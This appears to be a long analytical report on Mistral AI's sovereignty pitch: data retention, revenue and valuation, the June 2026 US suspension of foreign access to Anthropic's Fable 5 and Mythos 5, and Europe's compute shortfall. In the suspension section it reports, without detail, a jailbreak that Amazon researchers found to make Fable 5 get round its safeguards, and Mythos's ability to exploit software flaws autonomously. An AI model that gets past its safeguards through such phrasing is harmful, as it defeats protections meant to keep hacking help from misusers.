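The Next Web found support for the claim about keeping data in a court order that made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT logs during a copyright case. The order is a poor match because it excluded business customers and the court later lifted it. A much better match is Anthropic's rule, introduced in June, of keeping all prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the rule overrode Anthropic's existing agreements to keep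 no data, and that customers could not opt out. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The same article says that Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years and that its approved reviewers can read this material.

OpenAI, by contrast, promised eligible businesses in August that it would not keep their prompts or the answers, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic then relaxed its policy. Its *Covered Models* shows that in November 30-day retention was still the default, but eligible customers could temporarily have nothing kept. The company was also introducing a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

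Mensch was right about one provider's strongest models, but not about closed providers in general. Anthropic backed down after customers complained and while a closed rival was offering better terms. This supports his forecast that no one company will dominate, but it weakens his sales pitch, because those customers got better treatment without switching to open weights.

The contracts also count against the idea that providers learn from customers' data, at least by training on it. ConductAtlas, which tracks terms of service, quotes a clause in Anthropic's business terms that bars Anthropic from training models on customers' content. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make an exception for customers who opt in, and OpenAI has a similar rule. Customers can't easily check whether a provider keeps this promise. But The Next Web points out that Mensch offered no evidence that providers use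 customers' information to choose their targets.

The evidence that they compete with their customers is much better. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) recounts how Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 as a direct competitor to Cursor, a coding tool built largely on Anthropic's models. About a year later, the two products and Microsoft's Copilot had roughly equal shares of the AI coding tool market. Anthropic also cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, call this a "kill switch". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, and Brookings argues that Anthropic could apply this ban to any company whose application competes with one of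 Anthropic's.

Neither case shows that Anthropic spied on anyone. It cut off Windsurf over news about the company's ownership, and it could have worked out from the size of Cursor's bills that coding was a good market, without reading any prompts. But the provider of a closed model does have leverage over a start-up that builds software on it. Airbus has less to fear, because Anthropic is unlikely to compete with it. Most of the customers Mistral names are more like Airbus than Windsurf, and for them the danger is a price rise or a cut-off. Brookings thinks that even a cut-off does limited damage as long as other providers offer equally capable models.

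The Next Web objected that Mensch's advice leads to Mistral's own products, meaning Studio and Forge. A company that adopts them takes on a new dependence. Mensch says that following his advice means completely rebuilding a company's IT, and Mistral's chief revenue officer, Marjorie Janiewicz, told Nolan that most customers have very large, multi-year deals. If the insurer left Mistral, it would keep its weights, data and logs, far more than it could take from Anthropic. It would still have to replace Studio and the engineers who understood its system.

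### Revenue, customers and investors

Mistral has grown quickly on this strategy. Its revenue run rate passed $400 million in 2025, according to Nolan. Asplund, in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, estimates that it reached that level in January 2026, after growing about twentyfold in a year. The target for the end of 2026 is $1 billion. Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, report that the finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, said in September that Mistral was on track. Mensch expected to beat the target but gave no new figure, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion in funding*.

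Mistral could reach the target and still earn less than $1 billion in 2026. If its run rate climbed in a straight line from $400 million in January to $1 billion in December, the year's revenue would be about $700 million. The source of the revenue also matters, because renting out data centres may be good business but is little evidence of whether companies want open models. In July Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe.

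Mistral had more than 125 large customers in September, up from the more than 100 Nolan reported in August. A run rate of $1 billion across 125 customers averages $8 million each. At Large 4's list price, $8 million buys 3.8 trillion output tokens, more than 300 times what the invented insurer uses in a year. Customers who spend that much are presumably buying a lot besides tokens.

Mistral names several of its customers. The shipping group CMA CGM is giving thousands of employees access to Mistral's tools, in areas such as customer care. Airbus, BMW and the French electricity company EDF were the first customers for Mistral's industrial products, and the travel-booking company Amadeus has endorsed its plans for computing capacity. Mensch said in January that Mistral also worked with about ten EU member states.

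Samsung Electronics led the September round, which raised €3 billion and valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. These details come from the company's announcement, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026), and Mistral's law firm, Orrick (2026), reports the same ones. The EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity co-led the round. The valuation nearly doubled from €11.7 billion a year earlier, although €3 billion of the increase is the new cash.

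The new valuation is about 24 times the run rate that Mistral hopes to reach by the end of the year. Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion is about 21 times its estimated run rate, so investors are paying at least as much for a dollar of Mistral's sales as for a dollar of Anthropic's. Some of Mistral's investors are also customers, which gives them other reasons to invest and makes their contracts weaker evidence of demand than contracts with unrelated companies. ASML led the previous round and uses Mistral's technology in its own production, and Mensch plans a similar arrangement with Samsung.

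Open models, Mistral's part of the market, also bring in little money relative to their use. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models account for about 80 per cent of use and 96 per cent of revenue. By those figures, open models earn about a sixth as much as closed ones for the same amount of use. This is good for customers and fits Mensch's view that models are becoming a free layer, but it means Mistral has to charge for everything other than the models.

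Mistral has started to offer other developers' models. In August it said that its platform would host GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If customers are happy with such models, it's not obvious why Mistral should keep paying to train its own. According to The Paypers, Mensch answers that nobody knows how often Chinese developers will release upgrades, or whether China will restrict exports. Customers want to know that better models will keep coming, and Mistral can promise that only if it trains them itself.

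Nolan puts the share of revenue from the US and other places outside Europe at around 40 per cent. The 25 per cent figure that also circulates referred, in the January interview, to the share of Mistral's business linked directly to sovereignty, which covered governments and defence. It may not have included private companies that worry about a foreign cut-off. Even so, most of Mistral's business in January came from customers with other reasons to buy, such as price, privacy or a model that fitted their work, though five months later the US government gave them all a reason to think about sovereignty.

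## The United States suspends foreign access to Mythos, June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.

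Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, three days earlier. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders. Some of the first testers kept access to an older version, Mythos Preview, throughout the suspension. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco among them.

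### Reasons and legal powers

The government was worried about a jailbreak Amazon researchers had found for Fable 5, a way of wording requests so that the model does things its safeguards should block. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). An administration official told Axios that the government also acted because Anthropic had refused its request to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved it. Anthropic said the jailbreak had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could find too.

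Anthropic and the US government were already on bad terms. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Some observers therefore suspected a vendetta. OpenAI's treatment is evidence against this, since two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government. The motive hardly matters to a customer in Munich. If anything, a cut-off caused by a quarrel between an American company and its own government is harder to plan for than one aimed at Europe.

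Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

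Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both uses as novel. Customers use Mythos over the internet and never receive a copy, and the Commerce Department had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. The regulation on military intelligence names specific countries, but Lutnick used it to demand a licence for every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

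A court may decide that Lutnick exceeded his authority, but Anthropic complied within hours because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. A foreign government assessing its risk therefore has to assume that a single American department can end its access within hours.

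### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 approved American organisations, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees could use it too. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

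| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anyone | Approved US organisations |
| 10 September | Anyone | Also the EU's cybersecurity agency |

Fortune's profile of Mensch calls this a two-week shutdown of foreign access, but that is how long the approved American organisations waited for permission to use Mythos 5. Fable's users waited nearly three weeks, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited much longer. Anthropic had decided at the end of May to let ENISA into Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), but the European Commission did not confirm that ENISA had access until September. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA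 did not get. The order explains only part of the delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the two sides also argued for months about the nature and scope of the access.

To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that the Commerce Department can bring the licences back if Anthropic falls short or circumstances change. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It had trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless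 coding requests. Foreign customers regained access to a slightly more restrictive Fable, on terms agreed between Anthropic and the US government.

### Why defenders wanted Mythos

Nolan reported that tests had shown Mythos could find software flaws and exploit them by itself, running an attack from beginning to end. The same ability helps defenders, who can repair a flaw if they find it first. That advantage lasts only until attackers have a model as good as Mythos, which would make any unrepaired flaw easier to exploit. A few months of early access can therefore matter a lot to a power grid or a bank.

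Governments without access still get some of the benefit. If an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in a popular web browser, the browser's maker can send the fix to users everywhere. But no American company will check the software that a French ministry wrote for itself. Foreign governments had the most to gain from using Mythos on their own code, but they were also most uneasy about using it there.

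A month before the suspension, Mensch told French lawmakers that the army should not let Mythos scan its code, because this would create a dependency that is nearly impossible to reverse. He was speaking at the May hearing where he said Europe had two years to build its own AI infrastructure. He also claimed that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws as Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*.

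These two statements are hard to reconcile. If several models can do the job, the army could use Mythos this year and replace it next year. The dependency would have to come from something other than the model's ability, such as procedures and staff training built around one tool. There is a simpler reason for caution, however good Mythos is. The scan would send French military code, and a list of its weaknesses, through a system that an American company controls.

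Anthropic provided some of the best support for Mensch's claim about other models. After the order, the company tested other models on the flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to reveal. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both found the same flaws. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

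Anthropic had a stake in the results of its tests, since it wanted the government to lift the order and its case was stronger if the flaws were ordinary. The flaws were also a poor test of Mensch's claim. Anthropic had described the ones it first saw as minor, simple and already known, and Fable had found them with most of its safeguards in place. Anthropic still says, also in its own interest, that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model.

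Evidence from outside Anthropic is thinner. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported at the start of July that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund think tank, says that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Neither is much evidence about Mistral. Its Large 4 tied with a Chinese model on a cybersecurity index in October, but when Mensch spoke in May, his customers had only earlier models.

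Mensch was probably right about many ordinary flaws, but nobody has shown that he was right about the hard ones. He said that models from outside the US can suggest exploits too, but his direct comparison with Mythos was about finding flaws. Exploitation matters to defenders as well, because a scan that finds a thousand possible weaknesses isn't much use until someone knows which ones an attacker could exploit.

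### What changed afterwards

French politicians reacted within days. Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right National Rally, called AI a question of national sovereignty and wanted faster support for Mistral. On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that others can switch off, which is close to Mensch's comparison. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, collected these reactions in a commentary that disputes that Washington had used a "kill switch" on Europe. Europe does not seem to have been the target, since the order also took Fable away from Americans. But Philippe's point holds whatever the intention, because Washington plainly had the ability to cut off access.

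The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory" and called for stronger technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder. Some of the experts it cites wanted huge joint investment in European AI, which is somewhat like Mensch's approach. Others thought Europe could not compete and should instead secure its access through contracts and trade policy.

It is much harder to find spending that shifted because of the suspension. The best candidates are two intelligence agencies' decisions to replace the American company Palantir. France's domestic agency announced in June that it would use a French supplier, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart also changed vendors. The German Marshall Fund sees these decisions as a sign of where Europe is heading. That may be right, but Palantir sells data analysis software, and agencies usually take longer than a few weeks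 to choose a supplier for such sensitive work. Older worries about American technology probably influenced both decisions more than the suspension did.

The Commission has set aside more money for technology in its Tech Sovereignty Package and the EU's long-term budget, though it is unclear from either figure how much the suspension added. In July it also published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. A related project, a secure platform for testing advanced models, is due by the end of 2026. The platform will be more useful if American companies agree to supply their models, so this spending may tie Europe more closely to those companies.

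Mistral got a good deal of free publicity. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* that within five days of the order, Mensch was using the attention to announce a new open-weight model for the summer. Mistral's sales were already growing fast before June, so later growth is weak evidence that the order increased them. When Fortune asked Mensch about the week after the shutdown, he said it was "more hectic for our customers than for us".

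Nolan reports that the episode sped up companies' move towards systems that let them replace one model with another, but gives no figures. Such a system needs a router like the one in the insurer example, set to send requests to a second model if the first goes offline. The company still has to test its prompts on the second model in advance, because two models can respond quite differently to the same instructions.

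A router makes it easier both to leave a supplier and to come back. A company that had one on 12 June could have moved its work from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 that evening and back in July, while remaining Anthropic's customer throughout. The router would have protected it against losing a model, but not against losing a supplier, let alone every supplier in the United States.

### Testing the geopolitical premise

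Mensch's geopolitical premise, stated carefully, is that not every country will rely solely on an AI supplier whose government can cut off access. This is almost certainly true but not very interesting, because China already builds its own models. To support his argument, the premise has to hold in countries that now rely on American AI, and their other supplier has to be beyond Washington's reach.

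ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is an awkward case for Mensch's argument. It took Mythos 5 when it became available to the agency, three months after the suspension had alarmed much of Europe. It already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and also received GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). ENISA has spread its risk over two companies, but the US government can restrict both. If even ENISA goes back to American models, an ordinary company with less to fear will probably do the same.

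ENISA had a good reason, though, because a second-best model can sort invoices quite well but is a poor substitute in security work. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. The best model finds 95 of them, and the second-best finds 80 of those 95. If a defender repairs only what the second-best model finds, 20 flaws remain. An attacker with the best model will find 15 of those, and needs only one to get in. If the defender had used the best model too, the attacker would find none of the five remaining flaws.

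For ordinary work the case for leaving is weaker still. Suppose the best model is worth $120 a day to a company and the second-best $100, and that the US government cuts off the best one for 18 days every year. These are the company's average daily gains under three policies:

| Policy | Average value per day |
|---|---|
| Use the best model and do without during the cut-off | $114 |
| Use the best model and switch during the cut-off | $119 |
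| Use the second-best model all year | $100 |

The company should keep using the American model and have a fallback supplier. Mensch's premise would then be true, because the American company would not be the only supplier. But the fallback supplier would get about 5 per cent of the year's work, which is too little to pay for training frontier models. Mistral would do better if customers paid it to be on standby, as some power stations are paid to be, or if they used its models for routine tasks all year.

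The example assumes that cut-offs are short and come at random. A government that wants something from another country would choose when to cut access, perhaps during a trade dispute or a war, and could keep it cut for longer than 18 days. For an army, eleven good months don't make up for a bad one. Mensch's advice to own the model therefore makes more sense for armies and power grids, even if that model is noticeably worse. The German Marshall Fund expects roughly this split in Europe, with national security data moving to home-grown systems while businesses stay on American technology.

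Washington can also grant countries access, and it can use that power to keep allies close. Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Washington could easily go on to offer such a company the model on the condition that it drop its Chinese connections. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition that would set rules for frontier AI, including who gets access to advanced models. Countries in the coalition might get more reliable access than they had in June, which would give them less reason to pay for an alternative.

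If winning means controlling access, the United States, not Anthropic, was ahead in June 2026. Mensch is right that this gives other countries a reason to look for alternatives to American models. How many switch will depend on how far the alternatives lag behind, because the better the American models are, the more the US government can demand in exchange for access.

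## Europe's shortage of computing power

A company that gives up American AI still needs computing power to run the replacement, and Mensch thinks Europe is close to losing its chance to build enough. He gave his two-year deadline and his warning about a "vassal state" to the French parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026. Speaking under oath, he said that Europe had to start investing hundreds of billions of dollars immediately, according to the official record (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He based this warning mostly on calculations about electricity, some of which are wrong.

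### Why two years

Mensch bases his deadline on France's surplus electricity, which he put at nearly 9 gigawatts on average. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. American companies have enough cash to build data centres before they have customers for them, so he expects them to take most of the surplus within two years. Anyone who builds later will have to wait for new power stations.

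Mistral can't build that far ahead of its orders. It needs customers to sign long contracts that it can show to lenders, but Mensch complained that European companies don't yet realise how much AI they will use. He also said that France can't reserve the electricity for European companies, because European law requires neutral access to it. He wants governments, whose spending he put at nearly half of Europe's GDP, to buy from European AI companies.

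Selling the electricity to the Americans would not bring in much. Mensch estimated that electricity makes up about a tenth of the cost of producing tokens. He also said that providers sell tokens for about twice what they cost to produce, so electricity would be only about a twentieth of the revenue. Europe would also get some construction work and taxes, but most of the money would leave.

### Redoing the arithmetic

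According to Mensch, a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and can earn about $20 billion a year if customers buy everything it can produce. If half the capacity sat idle, or the price of tokens halved, revenue would fall to $10 billion a year and the profit would disappear. Google could survive a few years without profit, but Mistral probably couldn't.

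Mensch assumed that within five years AI will need about 1 kilowatt per person. For 400 million Europeans, this comes to 400 gigawatts, which would cost $20 trillion and earn $8 trillion a year. He put the French share at 40 gigawatts, but France has about 68 million people, so the figure should be 68 gigawatts.

The bigger problem is that the $8 trillion far exceeds what Mensch himself predicted European employers would spend on AI within three or four years, which was about 10 per cent of their payroll, or roughly €1 trillion a year. He told CNBC in June that European wages come to about 9 trillion, so employers who spent 8 trillion on AI would pay almost as much for it as for their staff. The data centres would also need more power than everything else in the EU combined, since the EU's electricity use averages about 300 gigawatts.

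Later in the hearing, Mensch gave the same figure, one kilowatt, as the amount needed per employee, but the EU has only about 200 million workers. He priced a kilowatt at €10,000 a year and said the total for 400 million people was 8 trillion, but the correct total is 4 trillion. The difference seems to be the provider's margin, because a kilowatt costs roughly €10,000 to provide under his first calculation, and the provider is supposed to earn twice that. The table applies his costs and revenues per gigawatt to three assumptions he made about demand and, like him, treats dollars and euros as equal.

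| Assumption | Capacity | Cost over five years | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt per person | 400 GW | 20 trillion | 8 trillion |
| 1 kilowatt per worker | 200 GW | 10 trillion | 4 trillion |
| 10 per cent of payroll | 50 GW | 2.5 trillion | 1 trillion |

Only the last row fits his forecast about payroll, and its capacity is an eighth of the figure he gave the lawmakers. It would still cost about 500 billion a year. American companies are spending more than that on AI infrastructure in 2026 (over $700 billion, according to CNBC's interviewer), but nobody has proposed spending nearly as much in Europe. The European Commission's fund for AI "gigafactories", announced in 2025, was meant to reach €20 billion, which would buy less than half a gigawatt at Mensch's prices.

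Current capacity is also far below 50 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 15 per cent of it in Europe. That is an average of 7 gigawatts for all European data centres, most of which were used for things other than AI.

The smaller total makes Mensch's warning about French electricity more convincing. France has about 15 per cent of the EU's population, so its share of 50 gigawatts would be about 7.5, slightly less than the surplus. The surplus would therefore cover France's need, and losing it to American companies could leave the country with almost none of the power required. If France needed 40 or 68 gigawatts, it would have to build dozens of power stations whoever took the surplus.

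Mensch said "trilliard" when he meant a trillion, and Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine, reported in English that Europe's AI market could be worth €1 sextillion, a billion times too much.

### Mistral's data centres

Mistral is investing €4 billion in data centres in France and Sweden. It aims for 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027. Mensch told the lawmakers that the target for 2029 is 1 gigawatt, though CNBC's interviewer gave the date as 2030. Mensch conceded that even a gigawatt would not be enough for Europe. It would be 2 per cent of the 50 gigawatts.

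For comparison, the developer Crusoe planned about 1.2 gigawatts for a single campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. The processor counts below use Mensch's figure of 2 kilowatts per graphics processor, which includes a share of the power used by the rest of the site.

| Site or target | Power | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's cluster in Sweden | 25 MW | 12,500 |
| Mistral's planned French centre, 2027 | 80 MW | 40,000 |
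| All Mistral sites, 2027 target | 200 MW | 100,000 |
| All Mistral sites, 2029 target | 1,000 MW | 500,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | 1,200 MW | 600,000 |

How much of this Mistral has built is unclear. Mensch said in May that the company already had the Swedish cluster, but he did not say whether it was running. He said then that Mistral often installs 40-megawatt clusters. He also said that Mistral owned the largest computing cluster in France and was training its new models there. The roughly 4,000 processors that trained Large 4 would have drawn about 8 megawatts. In October Constantin reported that Mistral planned to increase its capacity sixfold over the next year. If this is the plan to reach 200 megawatts, Mistral had about 33 megawatts in the autumn, less than 3 per cent of the Texan campus's capacity.

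Money is an obvious obstacle. A gigawatt at $50 billion would cost about twice what Mistral was worth in September. Even 200 megawatts would cost $10 billion, more than double the €4 billion Mistral has committed. Mistral does not have to pay for everything itself, because it buys and connects the servers while specialist developers provide the buildings, transformers and cooling, for which they will want rent.

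Mistral also needs customers. By Mensch's figures, a full gigawatt earns $20 billion a year, 20 times the run rate Mistral is aiming for at the end of 2026. Mistral would have to grow that much in three years or rent much of the capacity to somebody else.

Europe is also getting sites as large as the American ones. Campus IA, a project at Fouju, south-east of Paris, would use 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts, according to Arnaud Saint-Martin, a member of parliament from the area. He said that MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi, had put in €35 billion. Mensch described Mistral's stake as tiny and said that the site would supply both Mistral and giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. France could therefore have plenty of data centres and still buy its AI from American companies.

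### Nvidia, Microsoft and the shareholders

Mensch told the lawmakers that Europe obviously couldn't compete without depending on foreign suppliers. Mistral's processors come from Nvidia, and he told CNBC that this would not change in the short term and was "not that much of a problem".

He has a point, because dependence on Nvidia is less dangerous than dependence on Anthropic was in June. Chips that Mistral already owns would keep running after an export ban. If Mistral had bought its processors evenly over five years and retired each one after five years, it would lose about a fifth of its capacity each year under a ban. That would give it some time to find other chips or wait for the politics to change. The loss would start even more slowly for a growing company, which has bought most of its chips recently. But a ban would end Mistral's plans for a gigawatt of computing capacity.

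Mensch hopes to reduce this dependence eventually by creating demand. He told CNBC that if Europe builds enough data centres, chipmakers such as TSMC or Samsung will have a reason to open factories there. This would help with manufacturing, but a factory in Germany could still make chips that are designed by Nvidia and subject to American export rules.

The agreement with Microsoft, which is to spend billions on Mistral's European infrastructure, is harder to reconcile with what Mensch told the lawmakers. He complained that hyperscalers, including Microsoft, supply 80 per cent of Europe's digital services. He was also warning that Americans would take Europe's computing power while he planned to rent some of it to them. The agreement makes commercial sense because Mistral needs a large tenant with a long contract to persuade lenders, and it keeps control of the site. But capacity that Microsoft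 uses is not available to a French hospital. In June, before the agreement, Mensch told CNBC that some AI laboratories were asking Mistral for a lot of compute and that it was giving them some, while putting its other customers first.

American venture capital funds owned less than 30 per cent of Mistral in May. Mensch said he would have been delighted to take European money but there wasn't any, so some of the profits would go to the United States. Samsung's investment in September will have changed the proportions. Mensch has refused offers to buy the company and wants to list it on a stock exchange eventually.

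Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, told the same hearing that she would like the EU to define a sovereign cloud as one where no foreign entity controls the provider and American law never applies to the data. Mistral could meet that definition even with American chips and a large minority of American shareholders, but Microsoft's European subsidiaries could not.

Mensch defends these arrangements by arguing that sovereignty requires bargaining power rather than isolation. In *Who Controls AI?* (2026), a recorded discussion from a Paris conference, he said that a country can import some of its AI but not too much, and should export some for leverage. ASML shows how this can work, since nobody else makes its most advanced machines and American chipmakers can't easily do without them. Mistral's exports provide much less leverage. If models are becoming commodities, as Mensch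 says, an American customer who lost access to Mistral's models could switch to another company's within a week.

### The forecast and the warning

Mensch's warning to the lawmakers seems to contradict the forecast he gave The Economist two months later, because if no model dominates, Europe should always have several suppliers to choose from.

The oil market suggests how AI could have no single winner and still leave Europe dependent on others. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures, depending on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to make them. In one of them, "Brent Crude AI", tokens are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only companies the size of Exxon can afford to produce them. No single company dominates the oil market, yet countries without oil still have to import it. Mensch often compares AI with energy, and he told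 the lawmakers that the winner would be whoever had the chips, the processors and the electricity. Mistral AI's policy playbook, for which he wrote the foreword, calls control over AI and infrastructure "the only way to win the AI race". He may therefore expect several winners, with Europe among them only if it builds its own infrastructure.

Countries lack oil because of geology, but geology does not prevent Europe from building data centres in 2030. Mensch told CNBC that Europe's dependence on American services would last because the money Europeans pay for them funds research in the United States, which improves the next American services further. He called this a compounding effect.

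If compounding lets American companies pull away from European ones, it should also let the richest American company pull away from the others. That would produce the single winner that Mensch says is impossible. He could answer that the benefits spread within a region, as engineers change jobs and investors back rival companies. Hollywood, for example, dominated the film business for decades, though no single studio dominated the others. With this answer he could keep his forecast, but he would have to accept that the United States could dominate AI through several competing companies.

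Mensch's statements about prices also conflict. In January he described AI models as commodities. In May he told the lawmakers that AI was the high-margin part of cloud computing and that most of the rest was commodities. He also said that companies investing now would raise their prices once they had captured the market, and that oligopolies (markets with only a few sellers) would form. If models are interchangeable and several companies sell them, competition should prevent these price increases.

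The shortage of chips and electricity partly resolves the contradiction. Sellers of a commodity can charge high prices when there isn't enough of it, as oil producers did in the 1970s. If so, the high margins should last only as long as the shortage. If American companies build too much, Europeans who waited could rent the surplus cheaply. The chips in today's data centres will also need replacing by the early 2030s, so their owners will have to make most of the investment again.

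American companies would keep the land and, most importantly, the connection to the grid. New power stations can take ten years or more to build, so Europe's handicap would be serious but temporary. Governments can also change the law on who gets electricity first. Mensch called the loss of Europe's electricity irreversible, but his figures support a milder conclusion, that Europe could spend a decade overpaying several American companies for AI. That outcome is compatible with his forecast of no single winner, and it is still a good reason to build computing capacity in Europe.

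### The October dispute over frontier models

In the autumn, European leaders and executives argued about whether Europe should build frontier models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in September that Europe could benefit enormously from AI without developing the most advanced technology, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises the Commission on AI, wanted to concentrate on productivity. The argument, as Huxiu explains it, is that each generation of frontier models costs far more than the last, that Europe can't assemble the money or the compute, and that it would do better to combine other people's models with its own industrial data and expertise. Only 20 per cent of EU companies used AI in 2025, so there is plenty of room for this.

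Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, called the idea of a European frontier laboratory wishful thinking (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*). In October he said that software sovereignty was "kind of an excuse" for companies too timid to compete globally. He said he would rather see Europe pursue sovereignty in energy (Constantin, 2026, *Legora’s Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*). Mensch estimates that energy is the part of the AI business where Europe would earn the least.

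Mensch replied on 15 October with an essay called "Build or surrender". He called leaving frontier models to the US and China "a fundamental mistake" and compared it with the internet, where Europeans built applications on other people's platforms and their companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. He thinks dependence will be worse with AI, because the internet runs on open protocols that nobody owns, whereas the owner of a closed model can raise the price, restrict its uses or withdraw a version. He cited the suspension in June as an example. Five days later he added that applications built on foreign models would give Europe a "big trade balance problem".

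Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, agreed with him. According to Constantin, he said that Europe needed its own models and "the whole value chain of AI". His example was software engineering, where companies now spend some of their budget on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. When a Berlin company subscribes to an American model instead of paying an engineer, money that would mostly have stayed in Germany goes abroad.

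*Mistral-Chef* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, points out that Mensch's opponents also have a commercial interest, because their companies build products on models they buy. The article also argues that for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is as foreign as one from San Francisco, apart from the law that applies to it. Mistral had announced Large 4 without saying which licence it would have, so its European customers were waiting for a decision they couldn't influence.

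Open-weight models seem to offer a compromise, since Europe could run Chinese ones in its own data centres. Huxiu reports that a Mistral customer had recently done this and halved its costs. Mensch replied that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence", because someone else decides which models to release next and under what licence. This is true, but the dependence is mild, because the customer keeps the model it has downloaded and, as Mensch says, most work doesn't need the best model.

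In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron argues that Europe needs the most useful models, not the most powerful. Mensch told The Economist something very similar, but Caudron uses the idea against him, concluding that Europe should leave the race and concentrate on putting AI to use. That is probably right for routine work, though not for cyber defence.

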